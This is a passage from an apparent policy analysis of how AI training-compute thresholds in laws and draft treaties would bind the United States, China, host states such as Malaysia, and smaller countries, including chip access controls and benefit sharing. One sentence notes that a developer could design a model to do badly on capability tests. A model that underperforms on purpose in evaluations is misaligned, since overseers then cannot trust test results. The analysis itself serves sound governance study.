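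Errors of that size matter most for countries with few models. Aramco's model and the first of Mistral's two are both estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI labels both estimates low-precision. If the estimate for Aramco's model is modestly too high, the model falls below the threshold and Saudi Arabia drops off the list. France is a little more likely to stay on it, because Mistral's second model is estimated at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The United States would still have many models above the threshold even if half of its estimates were too high.

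DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, is below the EU threshold of 10^25 by a factor of 2.5. The Act would therefore not automatically presume that R1 poses systemic risk, although it is one of China's best-known models. The same is true of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, at 7.9 × 10^24. A threshold of 10^24 would include both of these important Chinese developers.

Epoch AI tracks models above 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, so one has to infer which states have models above 10^24. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 such models but don't break them down by country. All four states in the table must be home to some of them. The spread is wider at 10^23, where a little over half of the models in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* are American and a quarter are Chinese, but 45 come from the EU and 41 from Britain. The number of states at 10^24 is somewhere between the numbers at 10^23 and 10^25.

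A threshold of 10^24 FLOP plausibly catches South Korea too. The *AI Index* credits it with five notable models in 2025, compared with 50 for the United States, 30 for China, and one each for Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. But Epoch AI decides which models are notable by criteria such as performance, citations and number of users, so a notable model did not necessarily use 10^24 FLOP.

The claim that thresholds bind only the leading states is therefore most accurate at 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws. The 10^24 cap in the treaty drafts would already restrict middle powers and many smaller companies as well.

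### States with enough chips for a large run

A state can also have duties because of the chips on its territory, even if no local company has trained a large model. A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 29,000 H100s for 100 days.

American sites are far above that number. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest AI data centre in the world, with 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% of its maximum speed, it could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two days. The next four largest sites are also in the United States, and each has more than 750,000 H100-equivalents.

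China has at least one data centre large enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that Huawei's site near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia has had about 81,000 H100-equivalents since August 2026. That is about 5% of the capacity of Colossus 2, but the site could complete the run in about five weeks at the same assumed 40% of rated speed. ChinaTalk notes that the real performance of Huawei's chips is uncertain, and the run would take longer if they were slower than assumed. China may have no known model above 10^26, but it could train one at short notice. A rule at that level would therefore apply to only one state if judged by models already trained, but to two if judged by the capacity to train them.

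Malaysia probably belongs with them. *Diversion and resale* describes an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 of its chips at the company's sites. The chips are in more than one building, so combining them in a single run would be harder than at Horinger. Epoch AI's list of large data centres also includes two Malaysian sites.

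Other countries may already host enough chips in total. A state needs only about 0.15% of the world's AI compute to have 29,000 H100-equivalents, and Europe's 5% share is about a million. These chips are spread among many owners, and most are in use for other work. The public list of sites is also incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated in September 2026 that it covered 44% of the world's AI compute, so a country's absence from the list is weak evidence that it has no large cluster.

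Several governments and companies have announced much larger sites. Epoch AI's cluster data include the following plans, with rough estimates based on the electricity supply or number of chips:

| Host state | Site | H100-equivalents | Planned for |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Reliance, Jamnagar | 1.1 million | 2027 |
| France | Fluidstack campus | 1.3 million | 2028 |
| South Korea | Three-gigawatt site in the south-west | 5.1 million | 2028 |
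| Saudi Arabia | DataVolt, Neom, first phase | 0.5 million | 2028 |
| United Arab Emirates | Stargate UAE, second phase | 2.5 million | 2029 |

Even a tenth of any one of these sites, once built, would far exceed the requirement. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would then affect at least five more host states.

### A limit of 16 chips

Two ordinary eight-chip AI servers reach the MIRI draft's limit for unmonitored clusters. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a University of Oxford analysis that found 32 countries host data centres with the computing power essential for advanced AI. All 32 countries almost certainly have clusters above the limit.

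The true number is probably well above 32 states, because a university, bank or hospital can own 17 H100s in a country that has no large AI data centre. Almost any state with a modern data centre would therefore have to identify such machines, declare them and admit inspectors.

If inspectors divided their time by number of chips, the United States would still receive 72% of it, China about 10%, and all other states the remaining 18%. A low limit therefore gives nearly every government some duties, but most inspection would take place in the leading states. The first inspection may be the most expensive for a small country, though, because the country would need a law, a responsible agency and a register of chips before it could declare a cluster. The United States could spread the same fixed costs over millions of chips.

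### Host, owner and user

The company that trains a model often does not own the chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company. It also reports that SpaceXAI now owns Colossus 1, xAI's original data centre, and that Anthropic uses it.

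Inside the United States, this makes little difference to a treaty because the host, owner and user all answer to the same government, but it matters for American companies' data centres abroad. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that Oracle and other American companies are greatly expanding their data centres in Malaysia. ChinaTalk says the largest uncertainty in its estimate of China's remote compute is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that it associates with both Oracle and ByteDance.

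Suppose that Oracle owns the chips in Johor, which is not certain, and that ByteDance rents them for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Three states are then involved:

| Role | Company | State | What the state can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Data centre operator | Malaysia | Let inspectors in, check the number of chips, cut off the electricity |
| Owner's home | Oracle | United States | Require Oracle to keep records or refuse the customer |
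| User's home | ByteDance | China | Require ByteDance to declare the run or stop it |

Malaysia would have to admit the inspectors. They cannot enter a building without the consent of the state where it stands, regardless of who owns the equipment inside. The same rule applies to foreign-owned plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If Malaysia had not joined the treaty, inspectors would have no right to visit, although the United States could still order Oracle to cooperate.

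Under the approval procedure in the MIRI draft, Malaysia, as the host, would report the run and receive the inspectors, but the United States and China, as the home states of the owner and the user, would give the written approvals. Malaysia would be responsible for the site but have no say in what happened there.

The other costs would fall mainly outside Malaysia. The inspectors would examine ByteDance's training code, which would put Chinese commercial secrets at risk. If a cap prohibited the run, ByteDance would lose the model and Oracle would lose the rent. Malaysia would lose some investment and tax revenue, but no Malaysian developer would have to stop work. Inspection would therefore burden the host most directly, and prohibition would mainly burden the user's home state.

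ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use foreign data centres for large-scale training, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This objection seems weak for a training run inside a single data centre, where the chips exchange most of their data with one another rather than with China. Chinese rules on sending users' data abroad may be a greater obstacle.

Malaysia already does some of this work for other countries. *Malaysia is reportedly tracking the flow of Nvidia chips* (Lim, 2025) describes how the government began to follow shipments after pressure from Washington. The Taipei Times reports that a Malaysian investigation found no evidence that a set of suspect shipments contained advanced Nvidia chips. However, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch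 AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

In the Gulf, the host state and the developer's home state can differ. The Emirati company G42 is to build the Abu Dhabi campus that includes Stargate UAE and operate it with several American companies, and Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user. The United Arab Emirates would have to admit inspectors, but OpenAI would have to stop training. Under a treaty that assigned duties only by the developer's nationality, this would count as an American run, and inspectors might have no right to enter the site. If the treaty assigned duties only by location, the UAE would appear to be a leading AI state because of a model that an American company controls.

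### States bound at each threshold

In the table, a state counts as bound if it would have something to declare, inspect or stop today. The host column assumes a 100-day run.

| Threshold | States whose companies have crossed it | States with enough chips on their territory |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP (American state laws) | United States | United States and China, probably Malaysia, possibly several others |
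| 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | United States, China, France and, less certainly, Saudi Arabia | Any state with about 2,900 H100s; no reliable count |
| 10^24 FLOP (prohibition in Miotti's treaty and the MIRI draft) | The same four, and possibly Britain, South Korea and more of the EU | Any state with about 290 H100s, probably including most of the 32 with advanced AI data centres |
| 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster (MIRI draft) | Does not depend on training | At least 32, and probably almost every state with a modern data centre |

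## Whether the line stays above weaker states as training gets cheaper

A threshold that binds only the United States and China today may bind many more countries in 2030. Developers use more compute every year, and better training methods let them reach the same capability with less of it. A treaty can keep the threshold fixed, lower it to keep matching the same capability, or tie it to the largest training run so far.

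Heim and Koessler point out that the American executive order and the EU's AI Act both set a fixed compute threshold and told officials to update it. They contrast this with a threshold that adjusts by a set rule, such as one that is always a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run.

The table shows each kind of line over four years, starting at 10^26 FLOP. It assumes that the largest runs grow fivefold a year, the rate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use. The last column shows a country whose largest run is 10^25 FLOP today and also grows fivefold a year.

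| Kind of line | Level after four years | H100s needed for 100 days | When the country crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | After 1.4 years |
| Lowered as training gets more efficient | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 360 | After 10 months |
| Tied to the largest run | 6.3 × 10^28 FLOP | 18 million | Never, if the leaders keep the same pace |

### A fixed line

The country in the table starts ten times too small. At fivefold growth it reaches a fixed line after

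log 10 ÷ log 5 ≈ 1.43 years,

or about 17 months. But the fivefold rate describes the most compute-intensive models, and few developers in follower states have the money to keep up with those. A country that only gets its usual share of the world's new chips would take longer. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Europe 2031 measures AI compute by the electricity that data centres can draw. It puts current growth at 2.2-fold a year and expects only 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because chipmakers cannot get enough of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

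| Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|
| 5-fold | 1.4 years |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years |
| 2.2-fold | 2.9 years |
| 1.25-fold | 10.3 years |

The pace in the last two rows is probably too slow, because newer chips perform more operations with the same electricity. A single large purchase can also take a country over the line at once.

A country can cross a fixed compute threshold without catching up with the leading states. Europe 2031 projects that the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to around 370 in 2031. Europe's share would be roughly 5% in both years, but by 2031 that would amount to almost 21 gigawatts, more than two-thirds of what the whole world had at the start of 2026. The United States would still have a little under 70% of the total. Because a fixed threshold is set as a number of operations rather than a share of the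 world's compute, it would bind more European companies even though Europe was as far behind as before.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models will exceed the two thresholds in current laws. It extrapolates trends in data on models from 2017 to 2023 and samples possible outcomes for 2024 to 2028.

| Threshold | Known models in mid-2025 (Epoch AI) | Forecast for the end of 2028 (median) | 90% range |
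|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 33 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 or 3 | 81 | 45–148 |

If the numbers grew at a steady rate from the mid-2025 counts to the medians, there would be a little over 60 models above 10^25 FLOP in November 2026, and about ten above 10^26. No public count is recent enough to check this, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Stanford HAI found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than the year before, and that a few organisations increasingly dominate the frontier, but a year with fewer releases could still include more very large models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest runs have likely now passed 10^26 FLOP. Sales of AI chips have also kept growing.

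The forecast also gives the number of models but not the countries they come from. All 81 models above 10^26 FLOP could come from American and Chinese companies, and the fixed line would then still cover developers in only two states. That is less likely at 10^25 FLOP, where Epoch AI's list already includes French and Saudi companies.

Governments could raise the threshold to keep smaller developers below it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. Judging by the models with training compute estimates in mid-2025, that would release the French, Saudi and Chinese developers from the presumption of systemic risk.

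### A line that falls as training gets more efficient

A fixed line does not hold risk constant. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take

10^26 ÷ 3^4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

after four years. A developer would need about 360 H100s for 100 days instead of 29,000, and at 2025 prices the chips would cost $11 million instead of $900 million. To keep the same capability out of reach, a treaty would have to lower its threshold at the same rate. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, agrees that governments must lower the threshold if developers become able to train catastrophically dangerous models beneath it. Barnett works at MIRI, and the paper builds on the MIRI draft.

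Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that estimated it at 2-fold to 6-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) grouped models of similar capability and looked for those that used less compute than any earlier model in the group. The gains ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, though the paper calls this method "quite unreliable" because it had so little data. Barnett gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold across several studies.

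| Yearly gain | Compute after four years for what takes 10^26 FLOP now | H100s needed for 100 days | Years until 16 H100s could do it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,800 | 10.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 360 | 6.8 |
| 6-fold | 7.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 22 | 4.2 |
| 10-fold | 10^22 FLOP | 3 | 3.3 |
| 60-fold | 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP | 1, for about five hours | 1.8 |

A 60-fold gain is unlikely to continue for four years, so the bottom row mostly shows that the highest estimates are unreliable over a long period. But the difference between threefold and sixfold is enough to change which states the treaty binds. After four years, a threefold gain would put the line at 360 H100s, which would reach most of the 32 countries with advanced AI data centres, while a sixfold gain would put it at 22 H100s, which would reach almost any country with a well-equipped university.

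The rule is meant to prevent a capability, so it would spread to follower states as they became able to afford that capability. Much of the burden on a follower would therefore come years after it had signed, when leaving might be difficult. The leading states' share of the duties would fall from nearly all to most.

The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall too. Scher and colleagues point out that, at the threefold rate, the size of cluster that needs monitoring shrinks by two-thirds every year. Their limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and less than one after three. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. The researchers doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

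Scher and colleagues propose slowing the gains in efficiency by restricting research on better training methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. If most of them work in the leading states, as seems likely, the restriction would burden the leaders further and protect followers from a falling threshold. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require some limits on research. Those limits would have to work well, because a single discovery can greatly reduce the compute needed for training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

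Small developers may gain less from new methods than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two changes could account for most of the measured progress from 2017 to 2023. Developers switched from an older design, the LSTM, to transformers, and they found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The benefit of both changes depends on the scale of training, so part of what looks like steady progress over time may come from growing compute budgets. If so, a country with 360 H100s would not get the full threefold gain each year, and a treaty could lower its threshold more slowly. The finding rests partly on extrapolation, and future discoveries may not follow the same pattern.

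Heim and Koessler treat the rate of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast the line must fall. It could stay where it is or even rise if society becomes better at coping with models of a given capability, or if AI turns out to help defenders more than attackers. They also see a dilemma for regulators, because better methods let small companies and universities do more with the same compute. That is a reason to lower the line if the aim is to limit capability, but to raise it if the aim is to spare small developers.

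### A line tied to the largest run

The EU's AI Act already has a partly relative threshold. It is set at 10^25 FLOP but is meant to identify models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler take this to mean the most advanced models at any given time, so the Commission would have to move the threshold as the frontier advances.

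The largest training run known to Epoch AI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a line at one-tenth of that would be 5 × 10^25. Six models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list have estimates at or above that level, and all six are American. A line set relative to the largest run can therefore concentrate the duties even more than its supporters intend, and leave out China, the second most powerful AI state. A line at one-hundredth of the largest run would include China, but also France and Saudi Arabia.

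A follower would cross a relative line only if its compute grew faster than the leaders'. If its compute grew 2.5-fold a year while theirs grew fivefold, its distance from the line would double every year. The number of models above the line would also stay much the same. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts a median of 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. That fits the view of Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), published by the European Commission's research centre in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, that compute thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also think that using thresholds to track a particular level of capability becomes harder as methods improve.

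Dangerous capability can spread below a line that rises with the largest training runs. If training efficiency triples each year, matching a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP today would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in four years, or 1,800 H100s running for 100 days. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, the line would by then be at 3 × 10^28 FLOP, about 5,000 times what that model would need. Many countries could train such a model without having to report it.

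How much this matters depends on the danger. Heim and Koessler consider models beyond the current frontier the most important to cover, because they may have dangerous capabilities that nobody has seen or predicted. A relative line keeps the rules focused on those models. It is much less useful against a known danger, such as a model that can help someone make a biological weapon. That model would be as dangerous in 2030 as in 2026 unless defences had improved, however many larger models existed by then.

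A line set relative to the largest training run so far would also make little sense as a cap. If a treaty banned every run above a tenth of that size, nobody could legally set a new record, and the line would stop moving. The line is better suited to reporting and testing, which allow new records and so let it keep rising. A duty to report can therefore stay with the leading states as training gets cheaper, but a ban meant to prevent anyone from developing a particular capability would have to cover more and more countries.

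### Whether training compute still tracks risk

All three lines use training compute as a sign of danger. The computer scientist Sara Hooker disputed this in 2024. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her argument that the relationship between compute and risk is not stable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Thresholds also do not account for capability that comes from how people use a model after training.

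Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised some real problems but paid too little attention to the purpose of a threshold, which they see as selecting models for testing. Capability tests are a closer measure of risk than compute, but nobody can run them until a model exists, and a developer could design a model to do badly on them. Direct estimates of risk are still too unreliable. Their reply is a good defence of a reporting threshold but gives less support to a cap, which stops a training run before anyone can test the result.

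They also cited estimates that improvements made after the main training run could help a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute, but doubted that these would let it skip several generations. They suggested that regulators could allow a safety margin of about tenfold.

The link has weakened since then. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, found in 2025 that compute in the main training run had become a poorer guide to capability. Developers now get more of their gains from later stages, including reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. They recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to changes in the parameters, with specific exceptions. This would partly fix the measure, but it would still miss computation done while the model is in use.

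Much of the newer progress comes from compute spent after training, when a model produces a long chain of reasoning before it answers or tries a problem many times. Ansari's survey finds that the thresholds in the EU Act and the former American order do not address this use of compute, and neither does the less formal British approach. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) explains that this undermines a threshold because the abilities of agents that plan and act depend heavily on compute spent while they work. A regulator who sees no problem with models up to 10^24 FLOP may be reasonable in assuming that slightly larger ordinary language models are also acceptable, but the same assumption is less reasonable for agents.

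*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that using more compute to run a model below the threshold could make it as powerful as one above it. Many of the techniques for doing this plateau, which limits the problem for now. The paper suggests a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for all models and a lower one, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from heavy use of compute after training. Since reasoning models are now common, the lower threshold might become the one that matters in most cases, and it would bind many more countries.

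*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) would include the compute used to run a model in any measure of its performance. That might keep the burden on the leading states, which have most of the world's chips and can run their models at the greatest scale. Barnett similarly argues of the MIRI draft that if a model needs a lot of compute to perform dangerously when it is run, this may only be possible in large clusters that inspectors already monitor. But the amount needed is falling. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the same computing capacity supported nearly twice as much of this work.

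Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, raises the question of whose compute to count. Suppose a South Korean company uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model on the outputs of an American one trained with 10^26. Counting only the Korean company's own training would miss what the American run contributed to the model's capability, while adding the whole American run would give South Korea duties because of computation done in another country. The EU's recital falls between these options by counting the generation of synthetic training data, which would include the compute used to produce the American model's outputs but not the compute used to train it.

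A country that downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are available to anyone, gets the model's capabilities without a training run of its own, so no training threshold applies to that country. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the strongest open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

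This does not show that the risk has spread equally fast. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos detected no increase between June and September 2026 in the share of American adults who had experienced cyber incidents. But polls three months apart are weak evidence, and they would probably miss an attack on a company or a power grid.

Barnett worries about what governments would have to do once a catastrophically dangerous model existed. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few can run it. The parameters of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, roughly the capacity of a laptop's drive, and no state could prove to the others that it had deleted every copy. Governments would then have to monitor how people used small clusters, including those in countries that had never trained a large model.

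## Whether access controls belong to the bargain, and what could offset them

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It set its first reporting threshold for training runs a year later, and no treaty has a compute threshold. The access controls that follower states already face therefore did not result from such a treaty. A treaty could widen those controls or make them last longer, depending on how governments design it.

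### What followers would face without a treaty

Belfield calls the 2022 controls the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime for chips. Washington wanted to limit the ability of its rivals, above all China, to buy or build chips. Japan, the Netherlands and other suppliers joined because they shared that concern and valued their alliance with the United States. None of these motives depends on a limit on training, so the controls would probably continue even if every government rejected a threshold treaty.

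A treaty could leave a non-party worse off than it is under those rules. A government that the United States refuses today can turn to China. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how both countries offer AI abroad to win diplomatic support. China's Global AI Governance Initiative names "shared benefits" as a principle, and an American partnership pledged $100 million for AI in developing countries. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, both countries would normally refuse chips to non-parties, so a state outside the agreement could no longer play one supplier against the other. The loss may be small for now, because Chinese companies are short of advanced chips themselves, but it would grow if China's chipmakers caught up.

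A treaty would also be harder to reverse than an export rule. The US government abandoned the AI Diffusion Framework within four months, whereas the agreement in MIRI's draft might last for decades.

Members would do better, though by less than the MIRI draft first suggests. The draft includes a presumption of approval for sales of AI chips between parties, but the relevant article only forbids sales that the agreement's technical body has not authorised, and does not oblige anyone to sell. If Indonesia joined, the technical body would normally allow an American company to ship chips there, but the US government could still refuse the licence under its own existing law.

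### Whether a threshold needs denial to work

A duty to report large training runs can work without denying anyone chips. If a non-party trains a large model, the members get no report on it, but their own reports are still just as useful. The agreement between the United States and China outlined in War on the Rocks has this form, and it relies on cooperation from states that host data centres.

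A cap is different, because one large run outside the treaty could defeat its purpose. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years. They would prevent this by controlling chips. The need for such controls depends on how large a secret training run would have to be and whether anyone could find the machines. Scher and colleagues give rough judgements about detection. The training times below assume, as before, that H100s run at 40% of their maximum speed.

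| H100s in one cluster | How hard the cluster is to find | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | Perhaps quite difficult below this size | 10 months | 80 years |

A non-party would need about 8,000 H100s to exceed 10^26 FLOP within a year, which is close to the size that intelligence agencies can probably detect. Members of a treaty with a cap at that level could watch for large sites and put pressure on the government concerned, without controlling every sale. Exceeding 10^24 FLOP in a year takes only about 80 H100s. Nobody can count on finding those after delivery, so enforcing a cap at 10^24 requires tracking chips from the factory. The MIRI draft therefore denies chips to non-parties more because its cap is low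 than because it uses a threshold. Treaties with higher caps would also need such controls if governments lowered the caps to match better training methods.

Even a low cap requires denying chips only to owners who refuse monitoring, not to every non-party. Scher and colleagues accept this distinction for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips and might be unable to join for diplomatic reasons. They point out that Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and they suggest something similar for chips. A government in Africa or Latin America that wanted inspected chips without the AI treaty's other duties could ask for the same terms. Leading states might object that this would remove a reason to join. Encouraging states to join is an openly stated purpose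 of the draft's trade rules, but it is separate from preventing a secret training run.

Technology could also make access controls less restrictive. Belfield mentions chips with limits on how fast they exchange data with one another, which he suggests suppliers could sell to countries that they would refuse ordinary chips. A hospital could use the limited chips to run a finished model, but a developer could not easily combine thousands of them for a large training run. At the other extreme, Scher and colleagues consider a ban on making any new AI chips if monitoring proves impossible. That would treat all buyers alike, but states that already have chips would keep them, and everyone would lose the benefit of new ones.

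### Three designs and who pays for each

The possible treaties fall into three broad designs. The first requires states to declare large training runs and allow checks. The second caps training at 10^24 FLOP and denies chips to non-parties, as the MIRI draft does. The third has the same cap but guarantees its members a supply of computing capacity and access to AI models. No such treaty exists to provide evidence, so the table is an analysis of the burdens each design would probably impose. It leaves out the possible benefit of avoiding a catastrophe, which everyone would share.

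| State | Declaration only | Cap with denial to non-parties | Cap with guaranteed access for parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Reveals the size and timing of its largest runs | Gives up larger models and much of its lead, loses chip sales to non-parties | The same losses from the cap, plus a duty to supply states it may now refuse |
| China | Reveals the same information, stays behind and under American export controls | Gives up larger models and cannot match existing American ones | The same losses from the cap, plus a duty to supply others, but gains a legal claim to American chips |
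| Host state, such as Malaysia | Admits inspectors and keeps records for foreign companies | Also loses the rent from large training runs | Also loses that rent, but can count on chips for other work |
| State without large clusters | Almost nothing | Gives up the option of a large model, registers small clusters, still needs suppliers' permission to buy | Gives up the same option and registers clusters, but receives computing capacity in return |
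| Non-party | Nothing new | Loses most access to AI chips and risks sanctions or force if it exceeds the cap | Has no claim to the guaranteed supply; may also face denial if the treaty includes it |

A treaty that only requires declarations comes closest to placing its burden on the leading states alone. It also does least for followers, because every existing export control remains. Under a treaty that caps training and denies chips to non-parties, the United States would give up more training than anyone else, but a non-party could lose access to chips even for uses unrelated to large models. Guaranteeing members access to chips would best answer the followers' complaint, because it would compensate them for depending on others for chips. The leaders have the least reason to accept this design, because they would have to supply others as well as give up training themselves.

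### Assured access

Dennis and colleagues define benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to the economic and social benefits of AI. They divide what countries could share into resources for developing AI, such as chips and data; access to finished systems; and money from AI profits or taxes. Access could be conditional on joining a safety agreement. They compare this with Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered civilian nuclear technology in return for limits on its military use.

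Governments and companies have already made many promises of this kind. OpenAI's charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle. Belfield reports that the head of the 2025 Paris summit wanted a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. A follower cannot enforce such statements. The American pledge of $100 million would have bought about 3,200 H100s at 2025 prices, though the money was meant for more than chips.

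The treaty drafts add little to these promises. Scher and colleagues suggest access to AI infrastructure as a reason to join, but the articles on training and chips do not require anyone to provide it. In the draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, members may make voluntary contributions for safety research, training and the beneficial use of safe AI. A state that believes another has broken the treaty can complain to the Executive Council, whose listed remedies include extra monitoring, the surrender of hardware and sanctions. A follower that never received its promised computing capacity could not use that procedure effectively, because no article requires anyone to provide the capacity.

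Nuclear energy shows how easily one half of a bargain can be cut while the other continues. The IAEA both promotes nuclear energy and guards against its misuse. It pays for inspections mainly from compulsory contributions, but its technical cooperation fund depends on voluntary ones, so a government that wants to save money can cut its funding for assistance without cutting its funding for inspections.

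Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024), in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, argue that closing the gap in AI is a legal duty of cooperation, not charity. They base this on the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which commits its members to international assistance and recognises a right to benefit from scientific progress. They would judge arrangements by how they distribute benefits and burdens, whether they give poorer countries a voice in setting standards, and whether they build local capacity. The covenant is a weak basis for a claim against the most important supplier, the United States, which signed it in 1977 but never ratified it. China has ratified it, but its wording is too general to entitle another country to a particular number of chips.

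A threshold treaty would have to state the entitlement itself, and the form of access would matter as much as the amount:

| What a follower receives | Who can take it away | Main risk to the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | The provider, within minutes | Misuse, which the provider can monitor |
| Rented chips in another country | The owner or the host government | Forbidden training, which inspectors could detect |
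| Chips on its own territory | Its own government, or a foreign one if the chips have a remote off switch | The country might leave the treaty and use them for a large run |
| Published model parameters | Nobody, once people have copied them | Anyone can use or modify the model |
| Money | The donor, before payment | Little, unless it buys hidden chips |

The forms of access that best protect a follower often weaken the restriction most. A follower could keep using published parameters after a quarrel with the provider, but the provider could not recall them if the model proved dangerous. The provider can easily supervise access over the internet, but can just as easily withdraw it. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country could end up more vulnerable if it planned around shared benefits and the leading states then broke their promise. They also warn against conditions such as a duty to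 use only the provider's cloud services. They conclude that benefit sharing will probably need mechanisms to hold the provider to its commitments.

One such mechanism would be a reserve that the leading states do not control. The IAEA owns a bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough for about one large reactor core. A member that meets the agency's conditions can buy from it if politics interrupts its normal supply. An international agency could similarly own monitored data centres in several countries and rent out capacity under published rules. A reserve of one percent of the world's AI compute would be about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Unlike uranium, which keeps for decades, chips lose much of their value within a few years, so the agency would have to buy new ones regularly from the same few suppliers.

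Leading states have serious reasons to resist a generous guarantee. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which sharing technology makes a race more likely. A country far behind may stay out because it has little chance of winning, but it may decide to compete if the leader shares technology and narrows the gap. Sharing money, by contrast, makes losing less harmful to the recipient without improving its chance of winning. A cap that everyone obeyed would suspend the race, but the concern would return whenever a member considered leaving.

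That is a good argument against unrestricted transfers of chip-making equipment. It is much weaker against a right to rent monitored chips, because the MIRI draft already lets even non-parties rent them. Dennis and colleagues also note that sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI anyway. In January 2025 most countries could use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, though China, Russia, Iran and a few others could not. A guarantee of ordinary access would therefore be a small burden on the leaders while relations were good, and would be most useful to a follower after relations had worsened.

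### Time and money

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used a threshold to give poorer countries more time. It limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons once used in refrigerators and spray cans. A developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kg of the controlled substances per person each year could delay compliance by ten years to meet its basic domestic needs. The United States consumed more than 1 kg per person in 1986.

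Despite the extra time, China and India stayed out at first and asked for help with the cost of new equipment. In 1990 the members decided to create a Multilateral Fund to pay the agreed extra costs of compliance, such as the cost of switching a factory to making refrigerators without CFCs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Industrial countries finance the fund according to the United Nations scale of contributions, and it has approved billions of dollars for projects.

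The protocol also made the obligation to cut depend partly on the money. A developing country that cannot comply because funds or technology have not arrived may notify the other members. They must then decide what to do, and until their next meeting nobody may start proceedings against that country for non-compliance. Followers could bargain by withholding their cooperation, because the ozone layer would not recover if China and India kept increasing their use of CFCs.

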